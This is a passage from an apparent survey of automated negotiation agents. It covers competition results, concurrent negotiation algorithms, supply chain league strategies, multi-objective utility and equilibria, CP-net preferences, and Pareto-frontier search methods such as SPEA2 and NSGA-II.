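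The ranking doesn't support Aydoğan and colleagues' claim that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance. The two agents they class as pessimistic, SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent, came joint first and third, while the contingent agents in the final came joint first, fifth and eighth. One possible reason is that pessimism does no harm in some scenarios, such as the job hunter's, where the best deal in the current talks is the same whatever happens later. Contingent agents also need more computing time, and the organisers call memory the biggest challenge of the competition. As in the 2014 final, the agents also conceded differently, which makes the comparison less clear.

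Qualifying rank did not predict final rank well. ProbaBot fell from second to eighth, and UFunAtAgent rose from 11th to third. With so many repetitions, changes that large can't be due to chance. The opponents were stronger in the final, and the best way to value an unfinished set of deals probably depends on which opponents remain.

A later benchmark supports the idea that no valuation is best everywhere. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, let several parties make binding commitments in a series of two-party deals, with payoffs only at the end. Some games come from a generator and others from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. They compared three ways to value an unfinished state:

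- count only what the commitments so far are worth
- assume that the goals a party likes will be met anyway, and judge a new commitment mainly by the harm it could do
- assume that others will complete harmful goals whenever that threat is credible

None of the methods did best in all types of game. Counting current worth suits games in which each commitment brings a goal a little closer. When a goal gives utility only once every commitment is in place, a party may have to accept a loss first, and a party using the third method is more willing to accept one. All the players in these tests knew each other's preferences, unlike the agents in ANL 2025.

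### Several talks at once

When the talks run in parallel, the center agent has no finished deals to base its offers on. Claire, for example, could offer Tuesday to both friends and have both accept. About 40% of the protocols in the survey by Florijn and colleagues let agents cancel a deal, sometimes for a penalty, and one third require confirmation before a deal is binding.

Mohammad and Nakadai (2022), in *Concurrent Negotiations with Global Utility Functions*, deal with the case where a single agreement has no value of its own. Their method rests on a simple result. If the agent fixes its strategy in all the other talks, the best strategy for one negotiation is the one it would use in an ordinary two-party negotiation, with the utility of each deal replaced by its expected utility over the possible results of the others. The algorithm follows from this:

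1. Start with some strategy for every negotiation.
2. Pick one negotiation and draw random results for the others, according to how likely they are under the current strategies.
3. For each possible deal in the chosen negotiation, average the total utility over those samples.
4. Find the best strategy for that negotiation, using the averages as its utility function.
5. Move on to the next negotiation and repeat until nothing changes.

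To reach a precision of ε with confidence *c*, the agent needs −ln(1 − c) / (2ε²) samples. For a precision of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 600, regardless of the number of opponents.

The algorithm guarantees only that no change to a single negotiation would improve the expected utility by more than 2ε. Suppose both friends would agree to any day, and Claire's current plan is Tuesday with Ace and nothing with Bo, which is worth 0.7. Changing only the call with Ace would lower her utility to 0.5 or less, and adding a dinner with Bo would lower it to 0.3. The algorithm would therefore stop at 0.7, although Monday with one friend and Wednesday with the other is worth 0.9. The couple's search got stuck at a local optimum in the same way, by changing one issue at a time instead of one negotiation at a time.

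The agent also needs to estimate how likely each opponent is to accept each offer. The second version of Mohammad and Nakadai's method reuses its samples with new weights when these estimates change during the negotiation. It outperformed every other method in the experiment they show, while the basic version did about as well as an established method that handles fewer kinds of utility function. They name the size of the outcome space as the main limitation, because computing time grows in proportion to it.

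### The supply chain league

ANAC's supply chain league is the longest-running test of this kind of utility. Each agent manages a factory, and its score is the factory's profit. Non-negotiable contracts bring raw materials into one end of the chain and take final products out at the other. The factories in between must match what they buy with what they sell, and they pay penalties if they fail to deliver.

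The league has two tracks. In OneShot, products spoil at the end of the day, each agent only buys or only sells, and one day's deals affect the next only through how partners later behave. It resembles the target-quantity scenario with all the sellers negotiating at the same time. In the Standard track, factories both buy and sell, can store goods for a fee, and negotiate delivery dates, so today's contracts also limit which contracts are worth signing next week.

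Aydoğan and colleagues report that the 2025 winners of both tracks relied on rules specific to the game rather than on complex opponent models, for the second year running. ASO, which won the Standard track, sets a minimum price for each sale from its expected production cost and storage fees, so that every contract should add to profit. In the survey's terms, it replaces a global utility function with a local test applied to one contract at a time. The three OneShot winners were also simple. One prioritized avoiding losses over making a profit, one adjusted its demands to an estimate of the market, and one offered to share the gains evenly to reach deals quickly.

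Every finalist since 2020 had beaten the previous year's winner, but this stopped being true in 2025. The 2024 OneShot winner again had the highest score (1.0915), ahead of the best new agent (1.0896). In the Standard track, only ASO (1.009) beat the 2024 winner (0.992). The rules hadn't changed, and entrants could read the code and reports of earlier agents. The top four OneShot scores are within 0.0023 of each other, so there may be little left to gain in that track. The Standard track has wider gaps between its top agents, and its dependence on future deals leaves more room for planning, which none of these price rules include.

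## Agents with several objectives

Many negotiating parties have several objectives, unlike a factory manager in the supply chain league, whose only goal is profit. For example, a shop that hires a carrier may want its parcels to arrive quickly and cause few emissions, without having decided how much speed it would give up to avoid a tonne of carbon. Its agent can score a deal on each objective but can't combine the scores into one utility.

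Researchers call such a party multi-objective. They also use the word for a search technique in which an agent with an ordinary utility function treats its own utility and its estimate of the opponent's utility as two objectives, and looks for bids that do well on both. Unlike the shop, this agent knows what it wants and is looking for a bid that the other side might accept.

Objectives are not the same as issues. The parties settle issues, such as the type of vehicle, and one issue can affect several objectives.

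### Three contracts and no weights

Suppose the shop can get one of three contracts, with scores from 0 to 1 on each objective.

| Contract | Speed | Low emissions | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: air | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: road | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R: rail | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A deal dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Two deals are incomparable if each is better than the other on some objective. The shop can reject a contract with scores (0.4, 0.45) because Q dominates it, but P, Q and R are incomparable with one another.

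To choose among them, the shop needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns the scores into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. With a weight of *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on emissions, P gets *w*, R gets 1 − *w* and Q gets 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so no weights select Q, the balanced contract, although nothing dominates it. An agent that showed the shop the winner for every set of weights would therefore never show it Q. Even if Q scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would win only when *w* is between 0.45 and 0.55.

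A rule that maximises the smaller of the two scores picks Q. However, it ties Q with a contract scoring (0.45, 0.9), which dominates Q, so the agent needs a second rule to break ties. It also gives both objectives the same importance unless the shop first divides each score by a reference level. With suitable reference levels, such as a contract's own scores, the rule can pick any undominated contract with positive scores, but the shop then has to choose reference levels instead of weights.

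The scalarisation, the function that combines an agent's scores on its objectives into one utility, determines whether the issues interact. Suppose a basic contract scores 0 on both speed and emissions, Saturday collection adds 0.5 to the speed score, and electric vans add 0.5 to the emissions score. If utility is a weighted sum of the scores, each extra adds a fixed amount and utility is additive. If utility is the smaller of the two scores, either extra alone is worth 0 and both together are worth 0.5. So a party's issues can be interdependent even if each of its objectives is additive.

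### One deal or the average of many

Suppose the shop tosses a coin between air and rail. The lower of the two scores is 0 either way, so the average lower score is 0, which is worse than Q. But the average outcome is (0.5, 0.5), whose lower score is 0.5, which is better than Q.

*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two calculations. If the user cares about the result of a single play, the agent should average the utilities (expected scalarised returns, or ESR). If the user cares about the average result over many plays, the agent should average the scores first and then apply the utility function (scalarised expected returns, or SER). A shop with one urgent consignment should take Q, while a shop that sends one every week could alternate between air and rail. With a weighted sum the two calculations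 always agree, so agents with fixed weights never have to choose between them.

The choice between ESR and SER also affects whether a game has a stable outcome. Under ESR, applying the utility function to every result turns the game into an ordinary one, and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Under SER there may be none, as Rădulescu and colleagues prove with a small game. In an equivalent form, two players each pick 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the same pair of scores, 4 minus the total and the total. The first player's utility is the sum of the squares of the scores, so it wants them unequal. The second player's utility is their product, so it wants them equal. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the average scores equal by bringing the average total to 2. The first can then move the average total by at least 1 by switching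 to 0 or 2, so one of them always gains by changing.

Under ESR the same game does have an equilibrium. The first player picks 0 or 2 with equal probability, the second picks 1, and their utilities are 10 and 3.

Rădulescu and colleagues also show that a trusted device can sometimes restore stability by recommending an action to each player. In their example, it always recommends 1 to the second player, and it recommends 0 to the first player three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise. The second player expects scores of (2.5, 1.5), a product of 3.75, and no other single number does better. But their definition considers only switches to a single number. By picking 1 and 2 equally often, the second player would expect scores of (2, 2), a product of 4, so the arrangement is not stable if players can randomise.

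Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two results is never worse than the worse of the two. The smaller score and the product both qualify, but the sum of squares doesn't. An equilibrium therefore always exists when all parties want balanced results. Ropke and colleagues also prove that any equilibrium without randomising under SER is an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions.

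A negotiation usually ends in one definite deal, which has the same utility under both calculations. The calculations differ when an agent weighs a gamble, such as holding out for P at the risk of ending up with R.

In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study multi-step games in which players have several objectives but no fixed weights for combining them. They use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can improve one of its objectives without worsening another by changing only its own strategy. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that each one is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for some set of positive weights on the players' objectives.

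This is consistent with the finding that no weights select Q, because Lin and colleagues average the scores first, and the coin toss between P and R, at (0.5, 0.5), dominates Q. The theorem does not help the shop with a single consignment, because the contract the shop should choose appears in no such equilibrium.

Lin and colleagues also give a method for users who choose their weights late. The agents first explore the game without any preferences, then compute an equilibrium for whatever weights the users state. One round of exploration is enough for any number of later requests, provided each one combines the objectives as a weighted sum. The method assumes a program that can find exact equilibria, so it has no guarantee on computing time.

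All of these are games in which the players act at the same time. None of the proofs covers agents that exchange offers without knowing each other's utility functions.

### Offering only undominated bids

An agent without weights can at least avoid dominated bids. A result about negotiating teams supports this, because a team also has several objectives, one per member. In *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) prove that a deal that is Pareto optimal within a team remains so when the opponent joins the group. For another deal to dominate it in the larger group, every team member would have to like that deal at least as much. If nobody is ever indifferent between two deals, every member would prefer the other deal, so the original could not have been Pareto optimal within the team.

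If the shop never scores two deals the same, any contract on its frontier is efficient whatever the carrier wants. The carrier may still find it unacceptable, and the shop's frontier doesn't include every efficient deal. In tests with groups of five, the frontier of three members contained on average 68% of the whole group's frontier in domains with 6 to 23 options, and 32% in domains with 298 to 3,072 options.

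The filter also leaves too many bids. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues quote O'Neill's formula for the expected number of undominated bids when all preferences are equally likely. For 1,000 bids, it gives about 7 undominated bids with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. The number grew more slowly with each added objective in most of their real domains, partly because people tend to like the same films and books, but the agent still needs some way to choose.

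### Floors and priorities

An agent with several objectives can replace its single target utility with a floor for each objective. It proposes and accepts only deals that meet every floor, and it concedes by lowering the floors. The order in which it lowers them determines the deal. If both of the shop's floors fall together from 1, Q is the first contract to qualify, when they reach 0.45. If the shop holds its speed floor at 1 and lowers only the emissions floor, it ends up with P. A designer who chooses the order is therefore in effect setting priorities that the shop never stated.

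A stricter approach is a lexicographic order, which compares deals on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. A shop that puts emissions first would choose R, and would prefer an emissions score of 0.51 to one of 0.50 however much speed it lost. If scores have three decimal places, a weighted sum in which emissions count more than 1,000 times as much as speed gives the same order. Few people want such a strict priority, so a designer might combine the approaches by requiring an emissions score of at least 0.4 and then choosing the fastest contract that meets it, which is Q.

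An agent needs a rule for accepting incomparable offers. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, say that a rational agent will take one agreement in place of another unless it strictly prefers the other. This is reasonable for a single choice but risky over several. Suppose the shop has an offer with scores (0.6, 0.5). It swaps this offer for (0.2, 0.9), which is incomparable, and then swaps that for (0.5, 0.4), also incomparable. The final deal is worse than the first on both objectives. To prevent this, the agent can remember every deal it could have had and refuse any offer that one of them dominates.

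### Preferences without numbers

Some parties have no scores, only statements of preference such as "in summer I would rather go for two weeks than three". A conditional preference network (CP-net) stores these statements in a graph. Each issue has a table that ranks its values, and an arrow from one issue to another means the second issue's ranking depends on the value of the first. Each ranking applies only when everything else in the deal stays the same.

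*Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a hotel by the sea to one near historical places, and likes one in the mountains least. The traveller prefers winter in the mountains and summer elsewhere, and prefers to stay one week in winter and two in summer. One holiday is better than another if a chain of improvements, each changing one issue, leads from the worse to the better. No chain connects two summer weeks in the mountains with three winter weeks there, so the two holidays are incomparable. The first is in the less preferred season, and the second has the least preferred length for its season.

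*CP-nets* (2011) shows that an agent can find the best bid in time proportional to the number of issues. The agent fills in the preferred value of each issue, starting with those that depend on no others. Comparing two arbitrary bids with a CP-net is NP-hard in general, although there are fast methods for some simple graphs. This is a drawback in negotiation, where agents constantly have to compare bids.

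Aydoğan and colleagues therefore convert the partial order into estimated utilities, which an ordinary bidding strategy can use. They score each of the traveller's 18 possible holidays by the length of the longest chain of improvements leading to it from the worst holiday. These lengths run from 0 to 9, and dividing by 9 gives a utility. Both mountain holidays get 0.22, a sensible tie. But two summer weeks near historical places get 0.89 and three winter weeks by the sea get 0.44, although the traveller's stated preferences don't rank one above the other. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Heuristic-Based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation*, propose a different conversion based on the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

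In the 2014 experiments, agents with estimated utilities did almost as well as agents with a full utility function, and one of the conversions needed far fewer rounds to reach a deal. The opponents had additive utility. The domain had only six issues and 216 possible holidays, and the graph of improvements grows exponentially with the number of issues.

Li and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. Their protocol settles the issues one at a time, in random order, but lets the agents go back:

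1. The protocol lists the values of the first issue as branches of a tree.
2. In each round, each agent privately marks the open branch whose best possible completion it likes most.
3. When both agents have marked the same branch, the protocol extends it with the values of the next issue.
4. This continues until both have marked the same complete deal.
5. Each agent then lists deals that it finds equally good or incomparable, and the other may swap one of them in.

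With 100 yes/no issues and randomly generated CP-nets, each agent considered on average about 155 of the 10³⁰ possible deals and made 411 comparisons. The process took 30 seconds. With 25 issues of up to five values, it took five minutes, even though the agents made only 267 comparisons, because each comparison was much harder.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting deals are Pareto optimal, but they leave preferences with loops to future work. The couple booking a wedding venue have such a loop, because the month they want depends on the place and the place they want depends on the month. A CP-net without loops can't represent this, because it has a single best bid and every other bid can be improved by changing one issue. For the couple, no single change improves either June in the garden or January in the hall. CP-nets let one issue depend on another, but the versions that negotiating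 agents can use exclude loops like the couple's.

### Asking the user

An agent could also ask its user to score or rank possible results and build a utility function from the answers, as Rădulescu and colleagues suggest. If the shop says that it prefers Q to both P and R, for example, that one answer rules out every weighted sum of its scores. The agent can save its questions for when the answer would change its next move, such as when the carrier offers something incomparable with the bid the agent was about to make.

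Ranking bids in advance is more demanding. Bagga and colleagues gave their agent a ranking of 5% or 10% of all bids. In their largest domain, 5% is 781 bids, far more than most people would agree to rank. The agent fitted a function to the ranking, and its ordering accuracy was 63% to 85% with the smaller sample and 70% to 90% with the larger one. Both the function and the true preferences were additive, so the task would be harder for a user like the couple, whose preferences are not.

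### Searching for bids that suit both sides

An agent that knows its own utility function has a simpler problem. It considers its second objective, the opponent's utility, only because the opponent has to agree. Its target utility determines where on the frontier it bids, so it needs no weights on the two objectives.

If such an agent used weights anyway, it could miss deals in the same way as the shop. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2016) point out in *A Secure and Fair Protocol* that nonlinear utility functions can create nonconvex (dented) Pareto frontiers. Four deals from an earlier example gave the parties (1.0, 0.35), (0.9, 0.4), (0.59, 0.59) and (0.4, 0.9). Weighted sums can select only the first and the last. An agent that picks the best deal for its opponent among those worth at least 0.55 to itself finds the equal deal, (0.59, 0.59).

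kGAgent, a finalist in the 2014 competition, searched for the whole frontier at once with an evolutionary algorithm called SPEA2. Its designers, Shinji Kakimoto and Katsuhide Fujita, explain the algorithm in a paper in Japanese about a later agent (Kakimoto and Fujita, 2014, *二者間非線形交渉問題におけるパレートフロント推定を利用した自動交渉エージェントの設計と評価*):

1. Start with a random population of bids and an empty archive.
2. Give each bid a strength, the number of other bids that it dominates.
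3. Give each bid a penalty, the total strength of all the bids that dominate it.
4. Copy the bids with no penalty into the archive. If there are too many, remove those that are closest to others, and if there are too few, add the bids with the lowest penalties.
5. Breed new bids from the archive, change some values at random, and return to step 2.

For the couple and the venue, January in the hall dominates both January in the garden and June in the hall, so its strength is 2. January in the garden dominates only June in the hall, so its strength is 1. The penalties are 0 for January in the hall and June in the garden, 2 for January in the garden, and 3 for June in the hall. The archive keeps the two bids with a penalty of 0. A genetic algorithm that selects only for high utility, like Gangster's, moves towards the agent's own favourite bids, while SPEA2 keeps a spread of bids from one party's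 favourite to the other's.

The quality of the frontier depends on the opponent model. kGAgent's model counted combinations of values. In later tests, Kakimoto and Fujita found that counting pairs or triples led to better frontiers than counting single values, with no significant difference between pairs and triples. Pairs take much less computation, because a bid on 50 issues contains 16 times as many triples as pairs, and the agent has to add up the counts for every new bid in every generation.

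kGAgent's seventh place on individual utility in the 2014 final, and its last place on social welfare, are poor results for an agent designed to find efficient deals. Aydoğan and colleagues don't explain them, and the algorithm may not be to blame, because an agent can know a good frontier and still concede badly or fail to reach a deal.

The later agent suggests as much, because it also used SPEA2. It opens with its own 50 best bids and accepts nothing, since the estimated frontier is unreliable until the opponent has made enough offers. After that it offers bids from the frontier that meet a target:

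target(t) = (1 − t^d)·(1 − p) + p

Here *d* is the discount factor and *p* is the agent's own utility for the frontier bid that the opponent seems to like best, so the agent never plans to concede beyond that bid. With *p* = 0.5, the target halfway through is 0.75 without a discount and 0.65 with *d* = 0.5. The estimate of *p* changes during the negotiation, so the agent uses the lowest target so far and never takes back a concession. If the target falls to the agent's reservation value, the agent ends the negotiation.

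Kakimoto and Fujita ran 14 round-robin tournaments in which this agent met the ten finalists under the 2014 time limit. The agent had the highest individual utility and social welfare, and its deals were the most efficient. The table shows some of the average distances from the Pareto frontier and the Nash point.

| Agent | Distance from Pareto frontier | Distance from Nash point |
|---|---|---|
| The later agent | 0.054 | 0.142 |
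| Gangster | 0.092 | 0.183 |
| AgentM | 0.097 | 0.175 |
| kGAgent | 0.173 | 0.254 |
| DoNA | 0.204 | 0.282 |

Two agents from the same designers, both using SPEA2, ranked first and ninth of eleven on distance from the frontier. The difference must come mostly from other parts of the agents, but the paper doesn't compare their designs. The designers also knew the competing agents when they built the later one, while the finalists had entered without knowing their opponents. The test shows that an agent with a Pareto search can win on interdependent issues, but not that the search was the reason it won.

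### Pareto search in a learned agent

Bagga and colleagues combined Pareto search with learning in an agent called ANESIA. It uses NSGA-II, another evolutionary algorithm, which sorts bids into layers. The first layer contains the undominated bids, the second those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. A method called TOPSIS then picks one bid from the frontier. It weights the two utilities and scores each bid by

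closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

where the ideal combines the best value of each utility among the candidates and the worst combines the lowest values.

TOPSIS can undo the benefit of the search. Suppose the frontier consists of P, Q and R, and the two scores are now the two parties' utilities. P's closeness then equals the first weight, R's equals the second, and Q's is 0.45 whatever the weights. Since the weights sum to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so TOPSIS would never choose Q even though the search would find it.

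The agent learns how the weight on its own utility should change over time. One learned rule, used from 40% to 90% of the negotiation, set the weight to 0.6 − 0.75·t, where t is the fraction of time elapsed. The weight starts this phase at 0.3, reaches zero at 80% of the time and then becomes slightly negative, which a human designer would be unlikely to choose.

ANESIA's advantage over earlier competition winners holds only for negotiations that ended in a deal. The table gives results for ANESIA and some of its eight opponents from 23,040 negotiations across eight domains.

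| Agent | Utility when a deal was reached | Share of negotiations with a deal | Utility over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANESIA | 0.95 | 51% | 0.66 |
| PonPokoAgent | 0.89 | 74% | 0.76 |
| FSEGA2019 | 0.82 | 83% | 0.74 |
| AgentGP | 0.88 | 58% | 0.66 |
| AgentHerb | 0.45 | 100% | 0.45 |

Over all negotiations, five of the eight opponents did better than ANESIA. The best was PonPokoAgent, which picks bids at random within a range of utility, although it had the advantage of knowing its own true preferences. FSEGA2019 had the same partial information as ANESIA and still scored higher. In a smaller test against the three agents it had learned from, ANESIA reached a deal in 46% of negotiations, and its average score of 0.39 was the lowest of the four.

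Bagga and colleagues explain that the agent learned to be selective. A version without pre-training reached a deal 80% of the time and had an average utility of 0.67 over all its negotiations. Every version they tested used the Pareto search, so its contribution is unknown.

The domains were also too small to need an evolutionary search. They had between 48 and 15,625 possible bids, and the researchers found the true frontiers by checking every bid. The search used a population of 2% of the possible bids and ran for two generations. In the smallest domain, 2% is about one bid, yet the reported error against the whole frontier is only 0.006, which is hard to explain. Utility was additive in every domain, so the results don't show how well the search works when issues are interdependent.

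### Recent negotiation studies

Recent studies mostly give each negotiating agent one utility function with fixed weights, even when the setting suggests several objectives. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tests language models that negotiate the purchase of a car. Each side's utility is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights drawn at random before the talks. No deal is worth the same as the worst permitted contract, so an agent never has a good reason to walk away.

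*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* comes closer to including a second objective. It argues that automated negotiators struggle to sustain cooperative relationships and need to respond to a person's verbal and non-verbal feedback. But each participant's utility function is still additive and covers only the terms of the deal, so an agent that gave up 0.05 of utility to keep a customer on good terms would score 0.05 less.

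Among the methods for parties without weights, the CP-net conversions and Li and colleagues' protocol have been tested in negotiation experiments, and both date from 2014 or earlier. The floors, the lexicographic rules and the smaller-score rule are mathematically clear, but the game-theoretic papers that discuss such utility functions test them only in small matrix games, if at all. It is still unknown how much a shop would lose in real negotiations if its agent guessed the weights.
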